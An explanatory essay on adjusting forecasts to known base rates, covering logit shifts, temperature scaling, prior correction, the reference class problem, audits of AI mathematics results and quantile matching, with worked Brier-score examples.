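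In simulations based on the Estonian census, the joint model's estimates typically had about 30% less Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth than the shift's, and they were closer to the truth in 94% of paired comparisons. The two methods performed similarly on data from the 2023 Estonian election, in which 91.6% of survey respondents said that they had voted or would vote, but actual turnout was 70.7% after adjustments. The model that used only the survey was furthest from the official figures by age and gender. So the regional totals helped a lot, but the choice of method for using them made little difference. This result comes from only one election, and Niitsoo and colleagues could check their estimates only by age and gender.

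### What a correct base rate is worth

It is possible to work out the value of a correct base rate without knowing any individual answers. Let c be the base rate minus the average forecast, and add c to every forecast p. With y as the answer (1 or 0), the new Brier score is

mean of (p + c − y)²
= mean of (p − y)² + 2c × mean of (p − y) + c².

The average of p − y equals the average forecast minus the base rate. This difference is −c, so the last two terms add up to −2c² + c² = −c². The Brier score falls by exactly c², whichever claims are true. If the base rate is a long-run rate instead of the exact share of true claims in this set, the same calculation gives the expected improvement.

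The result requires every adjusted forecast to stay between 0 and 1. If some would fall outside that range, capping them at 0 or 1 brings them closer to the answers, so the improvement is at least c².

In the earlier investment example, with forecasts of 10% and 70% and a base rate of 50%, c is 0.10. Adjusting the forecasts to 20% and 80% improves the Brier score by 0.01. The gain grows quickly with the gap, from 0.0004 for a gap of two points to 0.04 for a gap of twenty. A base rate is therefore most useful for forecasters who are far too optimistic or pessimistic on average.

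But the adjusted forecasts may still be badly calibrated. If 20% of the first group and 80% of the second succeed, the adjustment removes all of the calibration error. If half of each group succeeds, the calibration error falls only from 0.10 to 0.09. In general, the calibration error equals the square of the average gap plus the variance of the gaps across levels of confidence. The adjustment removes only the first term.

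The logit shift turns 10% and 70% into about 18% and 82%, so it spreads the forecasts slightly further apart than simple addition does. Its effect on the Brier score depends on the answers. If 10% of the first group and 90% of the second succeed, the score improves by about 0.014. If half of each group succeeds, the score worsens from 0.350 to 0.353, even though the average forecast is now right.

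The logit shift has its own guarantee, which applies to the log score. For a true claim, the score improves by log(new p / old p). For a false claim, it improves by log((1 − new p) / (1 − old p)). After a logit shift of s, the improvement for a true claim is always s more than it would be if the same claim were false. The total improvement is therefore

s × (number of true claims) + Σ log((1 − new p) / (1 − old p)).

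The individual answers have dropped out of the expression, leaving only the number of true claims. Because the new forecasts add up to that number, we can replace it with their sum. The expression then becomes the total Kullback-Leibler divergence of the new forecasts from the old ones, which is positive unless the shift is zero. In the investment example, the average log score improves by about 0.034 no matter which investments succeed.

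Each adjustment is thus the safe choice under one scoring rule, and both guarantees are special cases of a more general theorem about projections. An analyst who cares about the Brier score and doubts that the forecasts are informative has a reason to prefer simple addition. But the logit shift is more convenient because it never needs capping.

### A shift or a stretch

We can also use a base rate to set the multiplier in Platt scaling instead of the constant. This requires fixing the constant at 0, which gives temperature scaling. But we can't tell from the base rate which of the two needs changing.

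Suppose a language model answers 200 questions and states 95% confidence in half of its answers and 75% in the rest. Its average confidence is 85%, but we learn that only 70% of the answers are right.

| Stated confidence | After a logit shift | After temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 87.5% | 78.3% |
| 75% | 52.5% | 61.7% |
| Average: 85% | 70% | 70% |

The shift is about −1 on the log-odds scale, and the temperature is about 2.3. Both corrections match the known accuracy exactly, but somebody who double-checks every answer given less than a 60% chance of being right would check 100 answers after the shift and none after temperature scaling. The true rates could also be 70% in both groups, or 100% in one and 40% in the other.

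Choosing between these possibilities requires some idea of what went wrong. If the questions were all harder than usual, a shift may be reasonable. If the model exaggerates the strength of its evidence, a temperature makes more sense. Temperature scaling also keeps confidence above 50% for questions with two options. A large enough shift could push it below 50%, which would imply the model should have picked the other option.

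If one of the two corrections is exactly right, applying the wrong one is still better than keeping the original confidences. The wrong correction leaves both groups off by about nine percentage points, which raises the Brier score by 0.0085 compared with the right one. Keeping the original confidences would raise it by 0.028 if the shift is right and by 0.023 if the temperature is. However, the base rate provides no evidence that either correction is exactly right.

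More detailed aggregate data do not necessarily determine how individual forecasts should be adjusted. The American prediction market Kalshi offered a contract on each of the 435 House districts in the 2026 midterm elections and separate contracts on the total number of Democratic seats. Tan and Xiao (2026), in *Reconciling District Prediction Markets and Seat-Count Buckets in U.S. Midterm Elections*, looked for adjustments that would make the two sets of prices from 30 July agree. The seat-total contracts gave them probabilities for twelve ranges, which is much more information than a single average.

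Their main model shifted the districts' log-odds by −0.181, enough to turn a 50% chance of a Democratic win into about 45.5%. It also allowed for a common national swing and flattened the probabilities from the seat market. Adding a multiplier to stretch the district log-odds reduced the remaining mismatch by 13%, with a best value of 1.22. Allowing districts in the same region to move together instead reduced it by 15%. With both changes, the best multiplier was 0.9999, which is effectively no stretching. The seat totals were thus about equally consistent with the district prices needing stretching or not.

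The target was itself a forecast, and Tan and Xiao note that their fit cannot show which market is closer to the truth. The median adjustment also changed over the year, from +0.052 before 27 March to −0.224 from 8 May onward. Shifting forecasts towards an uncertain total makes them consistent with each other, but it makes them more accurate only if the total is more accurate than they are.

### Prior correction for classifiers

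Machine learning researchers use a similar adjustment, called prior correction, when a classifier moves to a population with a different base rate. Suppose a bank trains a model on loans with a 2% default rate and expects 4% of its new loans to default. By Bayes' rule, the odds of default equal the base-rate odds multiplied by the strength of the evidence about the particular loan. If the evidence means the same as before, the bank only has to replace the base rate:

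new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds).

Here the odds roughly double, so a loan with a 10% default risk now has a risk of about 18.5%. Taking logarithms turns the formula into a logit shift whose constant comes from the two base rates instead of the average of the new forecasts.

The two ways of choosing the constant agree only under certain conditions. They agree in the earlier example of large and small studies if the change is a label shift. Correcting for the rise in the base rate from 50% to 70% then changes the forecasts of 80% and 20% to the correct values, about 90% and 37%, which average 70%.

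Under covariate shift, the base rate changed only because the new population had more large studies. The model had already taken study size into account, so its original forecasts averaged the new base rate of about 57%, and matching the average would correctly leave them unchanged. Prior correction would raise them to about 84% and 25%, with an average of nearly 62%. It is therefore worth checking whether forecasts average the new base rate after prior correction. If they don't, either the original forecasts were miscalibrated or the change was not a pure label shift.

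Language models can need this correction even without a change of population, because they may give some labels too much probability from the start. In *Unsupervised Calibration through Prior Adaptation for Text Classification using Large Language Models*, Estienne, Ferrer and colleagues (2023) had GPT-2 XL, an early model with 1.5 billion parameters, sort reviews by sentiment, news stories by topic and other texts into up to 14 classes. To measure this bias, they averaged the model's probabilities for each class over unlabelled texts. They then divided each probability by the average for its class, multiplied it by the share of texts expected in that class, and rescaled the results to add up to 1.

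One pass of this procedure may not be enough. For the forecasts of 10% and 70% with a base rate of 50%, it gives about 14% and 78%, which average only 46%. A refined version repeats the correction until the average forecast for each class matches its base rate. With two classes, this gives the same result as the logit shift, 18% and 82%. Estienne and colleagues found that it also gives the same result as logistic regression on labelled texts with the multiplier fixed at 1.

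The method reached its best performance with a few dozen unlabelled texts, and that performance was similar to that of calibration with labels. It worked both with class shares taken from data and with the assumption that all classes were equally common. The result suggests that GPT-2 XL's main problem on these tasks was a bias toward certain labels, which a constant can correct. It is weaker evidence about current models, whose errors may be different.

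With three or more classes, prior correction can change how texts rank by their probability of belonging to a given class. Suppose a model gives one story a 50% chance of being about sport and a 50% chance of being about business, and gives another a 45% chance of being about sport and a 55% chance of being about technology. If the correction divides the weight of technology by five, the second story's chance of being about sport rises to about 80%, while the first story's chance stays at 50%.

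### Language models and cancer trials

The c² result gives an estimate of how much a base rate would have helped in a study where the answers are known. Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, asked four language models how likely each of 675 Phase 3 cancer trials was to run to completion instead of stopping early. The models' average forecasts ranged from 65.8% to 71.4%, but 75.4% of the trials were completed, so all four averages were too low.

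Fezzi also recalibrated the forecasts with Platt scaling, which used the answers to individual trials. Fezzi fitted the curve on each half of the trials and applied it to the other half. The last two columns below are calculated from Fezzi's figures and do not appear in the study. They compare the gain from Platt scaling with c², the gain that the average gap alone accounts for.

| Model | Average forecast | Brier score | After Platt scaling | c² | c² as a share of the gain |
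|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65.8% | 0.101 | 0.091 | 0.0092 | 92% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 69.4% | 0.130 | 0.125 | 0.0036 | 72% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | 0.129 | 0.123 | 0.0016 | 27% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 67.3% | 0.223 | 0.148 | 0.0066 | 9% |

The percentages are rough because the published scores have only three decimals. For example, Gemini's share could be from about 60% to 90%. Adding the gap and capping the results at 100% could also gain somewhat more than c².

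Knowing the true completion rate would have improved Claude's forecasts almost as much as knowing hundreds of individual answers. This may be because its errors ran in the same direction, which a constant adjustment corrects well. Its expected calibration error was 0.096, the same as the gap between its average forecast and the completion rate. The two can be equal only if the forecasts were not too high in any bin. GPT-5.5 had an expected calibration error of 0.064 but an average gap of only 0.040, so some of its errors cancelled out in the average and cannot be detected from the base rate.

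DeepSeek's forecasts were much too extreme. It answered exactly 0% or 100% for 85% of the trials, and a logit shift cannot move such forecasts because their log-odds are infinite. The other 15% would have to rise by 54 points on average to close the gap. Ignoring the model and stating 75.4% for every trial would give a Brier score of 0.185, compared with DeepSeek's 0.223. Platt scaling did better still because it could pull the extreme forecasts inwards. (Fezzi first replaced 0% and 100% with 0.5% and 99.5%.)

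These figures may not carry over to trials with unknown outcomes, because the models had probably seen many of the trials in training. Claude produced the exact registry number for 69% of the trials from a description of the design alone. Its errors on unfamiliar trials could follow a different pattern, and a constant adjustment might then fix less of the error.

The calculation also assumes that the forecaster knows the completion rate for these trials. The older trials in the dataset, which started by 2015, had a completion rate of 84.2%. Adjusting Claude's forecasts to that rate would have guaranteed a gain of only about 0.0015.

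## Choosing the population a question belongs to

An analyst correcting Claude's forecasts of the cancer trials could use the completion rate of the older trials (84.2%) or of the whole dataset (75.4%). Every question belongs to many populations, each with its own base rate. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among them the reference class problem.

### One claim in three populations

Take a research claim that is a psychology finding, is surprising, and comes from a preregistered study, meaning that the researchers published their hypothesis and analysis plan before collecting data. Suppose that among 100 psychology findings:

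- 50 hold up when somebody repeats the study.
- 20 are preregistered, and 14 of those hold up (70%).
- 20 are surprising, and 5 of those hold up (25%).

The claim gets a probability of 50%, 70% or 25%, depending on the population. These three rates don't determine the success rate of findings that are both preregistered and surprising, though that seems the natural population to use. Suppose 20 findings are preregistered and 20 are surprising, with four in both groups. All four may hold up, along with 10 of the other 16 preregistered findings and 1 of the other 16 surprising ones. Or all four may fail, while 14 of the other preregistered findings and 5 of the other surprising ones hold up. Both cases fit the known rates.

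The philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who took probabilities to be long-run frequencies, proposed using the narrowest class for which we have reliable statistics. The rule works when one class lies inside another, as preregistered psychology findings lie inside psychology findings. We can't use it to choose between two classes that only partly overlap if nobody has reliable figures for the overlap. Also, if we keep narrowing the class, we end up with one that contains only the claim itself. Its base rate is 0% or 100%, depending on whether the claim is true, which is what we wanted to find out.

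The more a narrow class's rate differs from the broad class's, the fewer past cases it needs to be the better choice. Let T be the rate in the broad class, t the rate in the narrow one and n the number of past cases in the narrow class. Using T for claims in the narrow class adds (T − t)² to the expected Brier score. Using the share observed in the n cases adds t(1 − t)/n on average, because the share in a small sample usually differs from the true rate. If T is 50% and t is 70%, the narrow class is better once it has six cases. If t is 55%, it needs about a hundred. Since t isn't known beforehand, it is often sensible to use a rate between the broad and narrow ones.

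Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that versions of the classical, logical, propensity and subjectivist interpretations of probability all face the reference class problem in some form, as frequentism does. For example, a subjectivist treats a probability as a person's degree of belief. Allowing any beliefs that obey the laws of probability avoids the problem but gives no guidance about what to believe. Once the subjectivist adds that beliefs should follow known frequencies, somebody has to choose which frequencies. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) similarly argues that changing the interpretation of probability does not help with single cases, because the hard part is deciding which objective facts should constrain a person's confidence.

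Calibration does not determine which population to use either. Höltgen discusses the case of Angelina Jolie, whose doctors estimated her risk of breast cancer at 87%, presumably from data on women with a particular gene mutation. Doctors who grouped their patients differently could have given her a different estimate, and each set of doctors could be calibrated over its own patients. However, narrower classes with accurately known rates give better Brier scores because they improve resolution.

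Choosing a population is easier when someone is correcting confidence across a whole set of questions. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem efficiently when people make many predictions at once, though the tools cannot solve it for one individual. A logit shift needs only the share of true claims in the set, so the relevant population is the set itself. Whether a rate measured elsewhere is close to the rate in this set depends mostly on how the questions were chosen.

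### The forecaster's own track record

A forecast also belongs to the population of judgments the same forecaster makes in similar circumstances. Calibrationism is the view that a thinker's confidence in a conclusion should equal the expected success rate of judgments of that kind.

*Respecting All The Evidence* (Sliwa and Horowitz, 2015) describes an anaesthesiologist, Anton, who works out from complex medical evidence that a patient needs dose B rather than dose A. The hospital's chef then confesses to putting reason-distorting mushrooms in Anton's frittata. Doctors who have eaten such mushrooms prescribe the right dose only 60% of the time. In fact the mushrooms were ordinary porcini and Anton's reasoning was sound, but he has no reason to suspect this. Calibrationists say that Anton should now be 60% confident in dose B.

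White (2009), in *On Treating Oneself and Others as Thermometers*, asks whether people should treat their own judgments as they would treat the readings of an instrument. The argument for doing so runs as follows:

1. If a thermometer is right half the time and we have nothing else to go on, we should be 50% confident in its reading.
2. A person's judgment is also a more or less reliable indicator of the facts.
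3. Nobody may use a reading to vouch for the instrument that produced it.
4. So confidence in one's own conclusion should equal the reliability one would have expected before doing the reasoning.

Reliability here means a propensity to get things right, and a past record gives only an estimate of it. White states the rule but does not defend it.

The third premise stops Anton from replying that the evidence clearly supports dose B, so this must be one of the times when a drugged doctor gets it right. Schoenfield (2015), in *A Dilemma for Calibrationism*, calls this premise Independence and notes that calibrationism depends on it. Schoenfield also points out a weakness in the analogy. The thermometer's reading has to be the only evidence about the temperature, whereas Anton still has the patient's medical data.

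Sliwa and Horowitz object that White's rule makes those data irrelevant. Suppose a colleague, Anna, reads the same data, wrongly concludes that dose A is right, and hears the same confession. If she becomes 60% confident in dose A, she is as rational as Anton under White's rule. They therefore propose that each should be 60% confident in whichever dose the evidence actually favours, so only Anton's confidence is rational.

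Schoenfield argues that neither version works. If confidence attaches to the thinker's own judgment, beliefs qualify as rational too easily. Someone with an excellent record at simple reasoning about coins may see 100 heads in a row and conclude that tails is more likely next, and the rule would make that belief rational. Limiting the rule to people with positive evidence of their reliability hardly helps, since most of us have plenty of such evidence about everyday judgments. Treating calibration as necessary but not sufficient creates a different problem, because a person who has already misjudged the evidence may have no rational option left.

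If confidence attaches to what the evidence favours, the correction can be applied twice. In Schoenfield's example, a parent is 80% sure that their child will win a dance competition, then learns that their confidence in their children has always been 20 points too high. The sensible correction is to 60%, but under a rule that subtracts 20 points from whatever the evidence supports, the parent could reason that the evidence must support 60% and go down to 40%. The analogy with thermometers also doesn't support this version, since we attach a thermometer's reliability to its reading and not to the actual temperature. White had a related doubt about why, if the evidence may help to determine a person's confidence, it shouldn't determine it entirely.

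Schoenfield's tentative solution is to treat calibration as a principle of reasoning that guides a person from a judgment to a level of confidence, rather than as a test of whether the resulting belief fits the evidence. This suits statistical recalibration well, because an analyst who shifts a model's forecasts starts from the stated probabilities, whatever the evidence supports, and can improve them without deciding whether the forecasts were rational.

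Some philosophers, called "steadfasters", reject the demand for calibration altogether. *An Accuracy Based Approach to Higher Order Evidence* (Schoenfield 2018) lists several of them. A steadfaster could let Anton stay highly confident in dose B while doubting that the evidence supports it. Sliwa and Horowitz reply that Anton could then manufacture a track record without checking a single answer. After treating many patients this way, he could count every prescription as correct, note a success rate far above 60%, and conclude that the mushrooms had no effect. I think this reply is the strongest part of their case, and it applies directly to forecasters who never learn the answers.

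In a later objection, *The Fallacy of Calibrationism* (Isaacs, 2021) argues that calibrationism relies on the base-rate fallacy, the mistake of ignoring how common something is when judging a piece of evidence about it. To illustrate, suppose a variant of Anton's case in which dose B is right for 95 of every 100 such patients, and drugged doctors choose correctly 60% of the time whichever dose is right.

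| Doctor's conclusion | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose B | 57 | 2 | 96.6% |
| Dose A | 3 | 38 | 7.3% |
| All conclusions | 60 | 40 | 60% |

A doctor who concludes that dose B is right should be about 97% confident, not 60%. A calibrationist can answer that the doctor should consider how reliable conclusions for dose B are, and Sliwa and Horowitz mention reliability given the particular outcome. This answer handles the example but brings back the reference class problem. The doctor's conclusion belongs to the class of all conclusions by drugged doctors and also to the class of their conclusions for dose B, and the track records of the two classes differ by 37 points.

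Calibrationism still has defenders. Ye (2023), in *Higher-Order Evidence and Calibrationism*, sets out the difficulties of the traditional version before defending the view. Roush (2017), in *Bayesian Re-Calibration*, gives an equation for revising one's confidence in a claim q based on one's reliability on "q-like claims", and extends it to cases where the evidence about that reliability is uncertain. The user must still decide which claims are like q.

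### The cost of a wrong base rate

A correct base rate guarantees an improvement of c² in the Brier score, but a rate from the wrong population can make the forecasts worse. Let b be the rate the analyst believes, t the true rate in the set and m the forecaster's average forecast. The analyst adds b − m to every forecast. By the same algebra as before, the Brier score changes by

2(b − m)(m − t) + (b − m)²
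= (b − t)² − (m − t)².

A negative result is an improvement. The shift therefore helps only if b is closer to the truth than m is. (As before, capping can only improve the result.)

In the imagined case of 100 research claims, the system's forecasts average 60% and the analyst believes that 40% of such claims hold up.

- If the true rate is 45%, the change is 0.05² − 0.15² = −0.02, so the shift helps.
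- If the true rate is 55%, the change is 0.15² − 0.05² = +0.02, so the shift does equal harm.

The break-even point is 50%, halfway between the two estimates. Both true rates are plausible because replication rates vary at least that much between disciplines.

The forecaster's own average is also evidence about the true rate. Suppose the analyst expects the borrowed rate to be off by about 10 percentage points and the forecaster's average by about 5, with unrelated errors. The best weighted average weights each estimate by one over its squared expected error, so the forecaster's average gets four times the weight of the borrowed rate, and the target is 56%. Shifting the forecasts to average 56% improves the score by 0.0104 if the true rate is 45% and by 0.0024 if it is 55%. The shift would worsen the score only if the true rate were above 58%.

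The closer a forecaster's average already is to the true rate, the better matched a base rate must be to improve it. In the cancer trials, the older trials' completion rate of 84.2% was 8.8 points too high but would still have helped Claude slightly. The averages of Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.5 were only 6 and 4 points too low, so shifting them to 84.2% could have worsened their Brier scores by as much as 0.004 and 0.006, though capping would have reduced the damage.

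### Replication projects and building projects

Anyone relying on a published base rate needs to know who selected the cases. Early replication projects in the social and behavioural sciences found success rates from 39% to 62% (Liu, Gordon and colleagues, 2020, *Replication Markets*). The organisers of such projects typically sample a defined part of the literature and repeat every study that meets criteria fixed in advance. The resulting rate is informative about, say, experiments in certain leading journals during certain years, but less informative about a claim from a different field, or one that a user brings to an AI system because it sounds doubtful.

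Selection becomes a bigger problem if people use forecasts to decide what to replicate. Liu and colleagues hope to direct replication money this way, for example towards claims with low scores. Suppose a funder has 100 low-scoring claims and 100 high-scoring ones. It replicates 40 of the low-scoring claims, of which 12 hold up, and 10 of the high-scoring ones, of which 7 hold up. The raw success rate is 19 out of 50, or 38%. But the rates within the two groups are 30% and 70%, which implies about 50% for all 200 claims. To correct for this, an analyst must know each claim's chance of selection, and that chance must be above zero for every kind of claim. Liu and colleagues' design uses a decision rule with a random element.

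Some fields have no replication project. Liu and colleagues suggest asking forecasters for the average replication rate of a field, such as natural language processing. The answer may be useful, but it is another forecast and can be wrong in the same direction as the forecasts it is supposed to correct.

An old replication rate remains valid for old findings, because better AI models do not change whether a finding from 2015 holds up. It may not apply to new findings, since researchers may adopt better methods and AI systems may write or select more of the claims that people want checked.

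Planners of railways, bridges and other large projects apply base rates through reference class forecasting. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, developed the method from work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky on why plans are too optimistic. The analyst collects completed projects of the same type, measures how far each one's final cost exceeded its estimate, and adds an allowance based on those overruns to the new project's budget. Suppose half of past railways overran by more than 40% and a fifth by more than 60%. A railway estimated to cost £1 billion then needs a budget of £1.4 billion for a 50% chance of staying within it, and £1.6 billion for an 80% chance.

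Here the analyst picks the comparison projects, so a promoter could omit the embarrassing ones. Abandoned projects also drop out of the data because they have no final cost, although they may include some of the worst overruns. An overrun is the gap between estimated and actual cost, so a 40% overrun on past railways depends as much on the estimators as on the railways. If an AI system makes the next estimate without the past estimators' optimism, adding 40% would overcorrect. Actual cost per kilometre would be a safer statistic to use, because it does not depend on anyone's forecast.

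### An audit of AI solutions to open problems

Rates of correct AI answers are tied even more closely to one forecaster. A useful example comes from Google DeepMind's Aletheia, a mathematics research agent built on the Gemini Deep Think model. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, ran it in December 2025 on 700 problems that Thomas Bloom's database of Paul Erdős's questions listed as open. Aletheia's own verifier passed 212 of the answers as potentially correct. Mathematicians found 12 of these too ambiguous to grade and reached a verdict on the other 200:

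- 137 were fundamentally flawed.
- 50 were technically correct but answered a reading of the problem that missed Erdős's intent, often a trivial one.
- 13 correctly addressed the intended problem.

Of the 13 successes, nine already had solutions in the literature, and four seemed new. Two of those four solved only one part of a multi-part problem.

The same audit therefore supports very different base rates:

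| Population | Technically correct | Solves the intended problem | Seems new |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 200 graded answers | 31.5% | 6.5% | 2% |
| All 700 problems, counting ungraded answers as failures | 9% | 1.9% | 0.6% |

Confusing two of these rates could make confidence estimates less accurate. Suppose a model's average confidence that its graded answers solve the intended problems is 20%. Shifting that average to the true rate, 6.5%, would improve the Brier score by about 0.018. Shifting it to the rate for technical correctness, 31.5%, would worsen the score by about 0.044.

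*From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against reading 13 out of 700 as a success rate for proofs. The 13 include solutions the system only found in the literature, and the 700 include problems that were never really open. In Bloom's database, "open" means roughly that at least one mathematician searched online for a published solution and didn't find one.

The selection and grading of answers add further uncertainty. Nobody graded the 488 answers that the verifier did not pass, so the audit cannot show how many of them were good solutions. Most of the mathematicians in the first round of human grading were not experts in the relevant area, and Feng and colleagues accepted noisier judgments there to save the experts' time. Even careful graders disagreed about the original solution to problem 1051. Four of five mathematicians accepted it, but the fifth found one step too loose, and they still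 disagreed after debating it.

Novelty was harder to establish than correctness. The count of apparently new solutions was once as high as nine. An earlier version of the study reported five, and the count later fell to four. Feng and colleagues attribute every reduction to what they found in the literature, not to mathematical mistakes, and call their classification at best an upper bound on novelty. A base rate for new results can therefore keep falling after grading ends.

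It can also become outdated as models improve. Feng and colleagues judged that none of the four new solutions amounted to a research paper on its own. On 20 May 2026, less than six months after the Aletheia run, OpenAI announced that a general-purpose model had disproved Erdős's conjecture on the planar unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among n points can be exactly one unit apart. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) reports that the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers would have recommended the result to the *Annals of Mathematics* without hesitation. The problem is number 90 in Bloom's database and was not among Aletheia's 13 successes.

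*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) recounts that in August OpenAI released results on ten open problems from Astra, a then-unreleased model, with proofs in the formal language Lean for all ten. A computer can check such proofs line by line, so Aletheia's 31.5% is irrelevant to whether they are correct. The computer check doesn't establish how many of the proofs address the intended problem. Feng and colleagues point out that an expert still has to confirm that a formal statement means what its author intended.

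These later successes do not provide a new base rate, because a list of solved problems leaves out failed attempts. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) presents its table of AI results on open problems as evidence about the kinds of claims people are making, not as a definitive count of problems solved.

The population of open problems is changing too. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open research problems, dropped one question because the answer was already in the literature and reclassified four that were resolved in 2026, including the irrationality of ζ(5). Removing solved problems makes the remaining list harder on average. If a model can solve 10 problems on a list of 100 and those 10 are removed, its success rate on the other 90 is zero, even though the model is no worse. A stronger model may solve some of those 90, but we can't infer how many from the old 10%.

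## Matching the whole distribution of confidences

Even a base rate from the right population corrects only the average forecast. A more ambitious proposal is to match a whole distribution of confidences. The analyst records how often forecasters who were calibrated on resolved questions said 5%, 50%, 90% and so on, then relabels the AI's confidences on the unanswered questions so that the AI uses each level as often as they did. Statisticians call this quantile matching, or quantile mapping.

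### The procedure on ten forecasts

Suppose an AI system gives ten research claims probabilities between 52% and 81%, with an average of 64%. A group of people who forecast older claims, since checked, were calibrated and used a much wider range. Quantile matching takes four steps:

1. Sort the AI's forecasts from lowest to highest.
2. Sort the source's forecasts in the same way and cut them into ten equal groups.
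3. Take the middle forecast of each group.
4. Replace the AI's lowest forecast with the lowest of these ten values, its second lowest with the second lowest, and so on.

| Rank | AI's forecast | Matched forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 5% |
| 2 | 55% | 10% |
| 3 | 58% | 15% |
| 4 | 60% | 25% |
| 5 | 61% | 40% |
| 6 | 63% | 60% |
| 7 | 66% | 75% |
| 8 | 70% | 85% |
| 9 | 74% | 90% |
| 10 | 81% | 95% |

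For large sets of forecasts, let F(p) be the share of the AI's forecasts at or below p, and let G be the same function for the source. The matched forecast for p is G⁻¹(F(p)).

The matched forecasts average 50%, like the source's. A logit shift to that average would have left the forecasts between about 37% and 70%, so most of the change is in the spread. Quantile matching needs no answers to the new questions, and it is more flexible than Platt scaling because the curve from old to new forecasts can have any rising shape. However, it has trouble with ties, such as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's many cancer-trial forecasts of exactly 100%, because tied forecasts have no order.

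The method rests on three premises:

- The source's forecasts are calibrated.
- The new questions are as predictable as the resolved ones.
- The AI ranks the new questions as well as the source ranked the old ones.

If all three hold, the share of true claims at each rank equals the matched forecast at that rank, so the AI is calibrated. The match is not evidence that they hold, because the pairing argument shows that a forecaster can have the right distribution of confidences and still be miscalibrated at every confidence level.

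### Finding a calibrated source

The source's calibration is the easiest premise to check because its questions have known answers. *Partial Information Framework* (Satopää, Jensen and colleagues, 2015) reports that researchers have found several calibrated groups of experts, including meteorologists, experienced tournament bridge players and bookmakers.

Prediction markets are an attractive source because they cover many questions, but their prices can differ from the actual probabilities. A contract pays $1 if an event happens, so people often read a price of 75 cents as a 75% chance. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, tested this reading on 353 million trades from Kalshi and Polymarket. On Kalshi, a price of 75 cents corresponded to a probability of about 89% in politics and 69% in weather.

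The correction also depends on how far ahead people trade. Le fitted Platt scaling separately for different subjects, trade sizes and times before closing. The multiplier averaged 0.99 in the last hour, so those prices needed almost no correction. It averaged 1.32 more than a month ahead, where prices were too close to 50%. An AI matched to those long-range prices without correction would be underconfident too.

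If the source is miscalibrated, the analyst can recalibrate it on its own resolved questions before copying its distribution of confidences. Prediction markets need a separate calibration curve for each subject and time horizon, with enough resolved contracts to fit each curve.

### Questions that are equally predictable

A perfectly calibrated forecaster's distribution of confidences depends on what the forecaster knows. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) uses a game in which a fair coin is tossed twice and forecasters give the probability of two heads. Before the first toss, the right forecast is always 25%. A forecaster who has seen the first toss should say 0% after tails and 50% after heads. After both tosses, the forecaster should say 100% a quarter of the time and 0% otherwise. The forecasts are calibrated at every stage, but making those at one stage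 match the distribution from another would make them less accurate.

Most forecasting records come from questions that were close to being resolved, and forecasters usually have more evidence about those than about long-range questions. For example, all the questions in the spring 2026 tournament run by the forecasting platform Metaculus resolved between January and May of that year. The spread of confidences that suited those questions would probably be too wide for questions about 2060. In open research, the questions already resolved may also have been easier to predict than those still open.

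Base rates can differ too. Le reports that 24.0% of Kalshi's resolved weather contracts paid out, compared with 41.3% of its sports contracts. An analyst who matched sports forecasts to a calibrated weather source would make them about 17 percentage points too low on average. The squared gap between the average forecast and the base rate, a term in Yates's version of the Brier score, would be 0.03.

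Some AI forecasting systems already use a simpler correction, which multiplies the log-odds of each forecast by a fixed number. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that used √3 (about 1.73), on the grounds that language models' forecasts are too close to 50%. This turns a 70% forecast into about 81%. The correction helped the system, whose performance on the ForecastBench benchmark was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records).

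The same multiplier worsened the Brier score of the system in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) from 0.1517 to 0.1542. It also made the system's probabilities for claims and their negations less consistent with each other, raising the squared error on that measure by 61%.

A third system needed the opposite correction. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) fitted Platt scaling to the forecasts of InfoDelphi, a system in which several AI agents deliberate. On one set of questions, PolyGym, the best multiplier was 0.562 and the best constant was −0.508, which together turn a 70% forecast into about 49%. The fitted values differed substantially on a second set, FutureX.

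Corrections borrowed from other data do sometimes transfer. A rule that pulled InfoDelphi's forecasts towards 30%, with settings chosen without FutureX, gave a Brier score of 0.2006 on FutureX, slightly better than the 0.2033 from Platt scaling fitted to the FutureX answers. These experiments test simple formulas rather than quantile matching, but they bear on the same assumption, that the right amount of spread for one system and set of questions will suit another.

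### What a wider spread claims

Changing the spread of a forecaster's confidences amounts to a claim about how much it knows. To see why, let X be a calibrated forecast and Y the answer, 1 or 0. Calibration means that the average of Y among questions with forecast X is X. It follows that the mean of Y equals the mean of X, and that the mean of XY equals the mean of X². Therefore

Cov(X, Y) = mean of XY − (mean of X)(mean of Y)
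= mean of X² − (mean of X)²
= Var(X).

For a calibrated forecaster, the variance of the forecasts equals their covariance with the answers. The 2015 paper by Satopää and colleagues includes this result and treats the variance as a measure of information. A calibrated forecaster who learns more has more variable forecasts. The variance reaches its maximum, the variance of the answers, when every forecast is 0% or 100% and correct.

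Substituting the identity into Yates's formula gives

Brier score = Var(Y) − Var(X).

*Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017) uses an equivalent formula, the mean of Y² minus the mean of X². Any increase in the variance of a calibrated forecaster's confidences must therefore improve the score.

The ten matched forecasts in the table have a variance of about 0.11. If half the claims are true, calibrated forecasts with that spread would have an expected Brier score of about 0.14. The logit-shifted forecasts have a narrower spread and would have an expected score of about 0.24 if they were calibrated. Matching adds no information about the claims, so the better score comes entirely from the assumption that the AI ranks claims as well as the source does.

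Now suppose the AI ranks less well. Let V be the variance that matching imposes and C the actual covariance between the matched forecasts and the answers. If the average is right, the Brier score is

V + Var(Y) − 2C.

Always stating the base rate scores Var(Y), so the matched forecasts beat it only if C is more than half of V.

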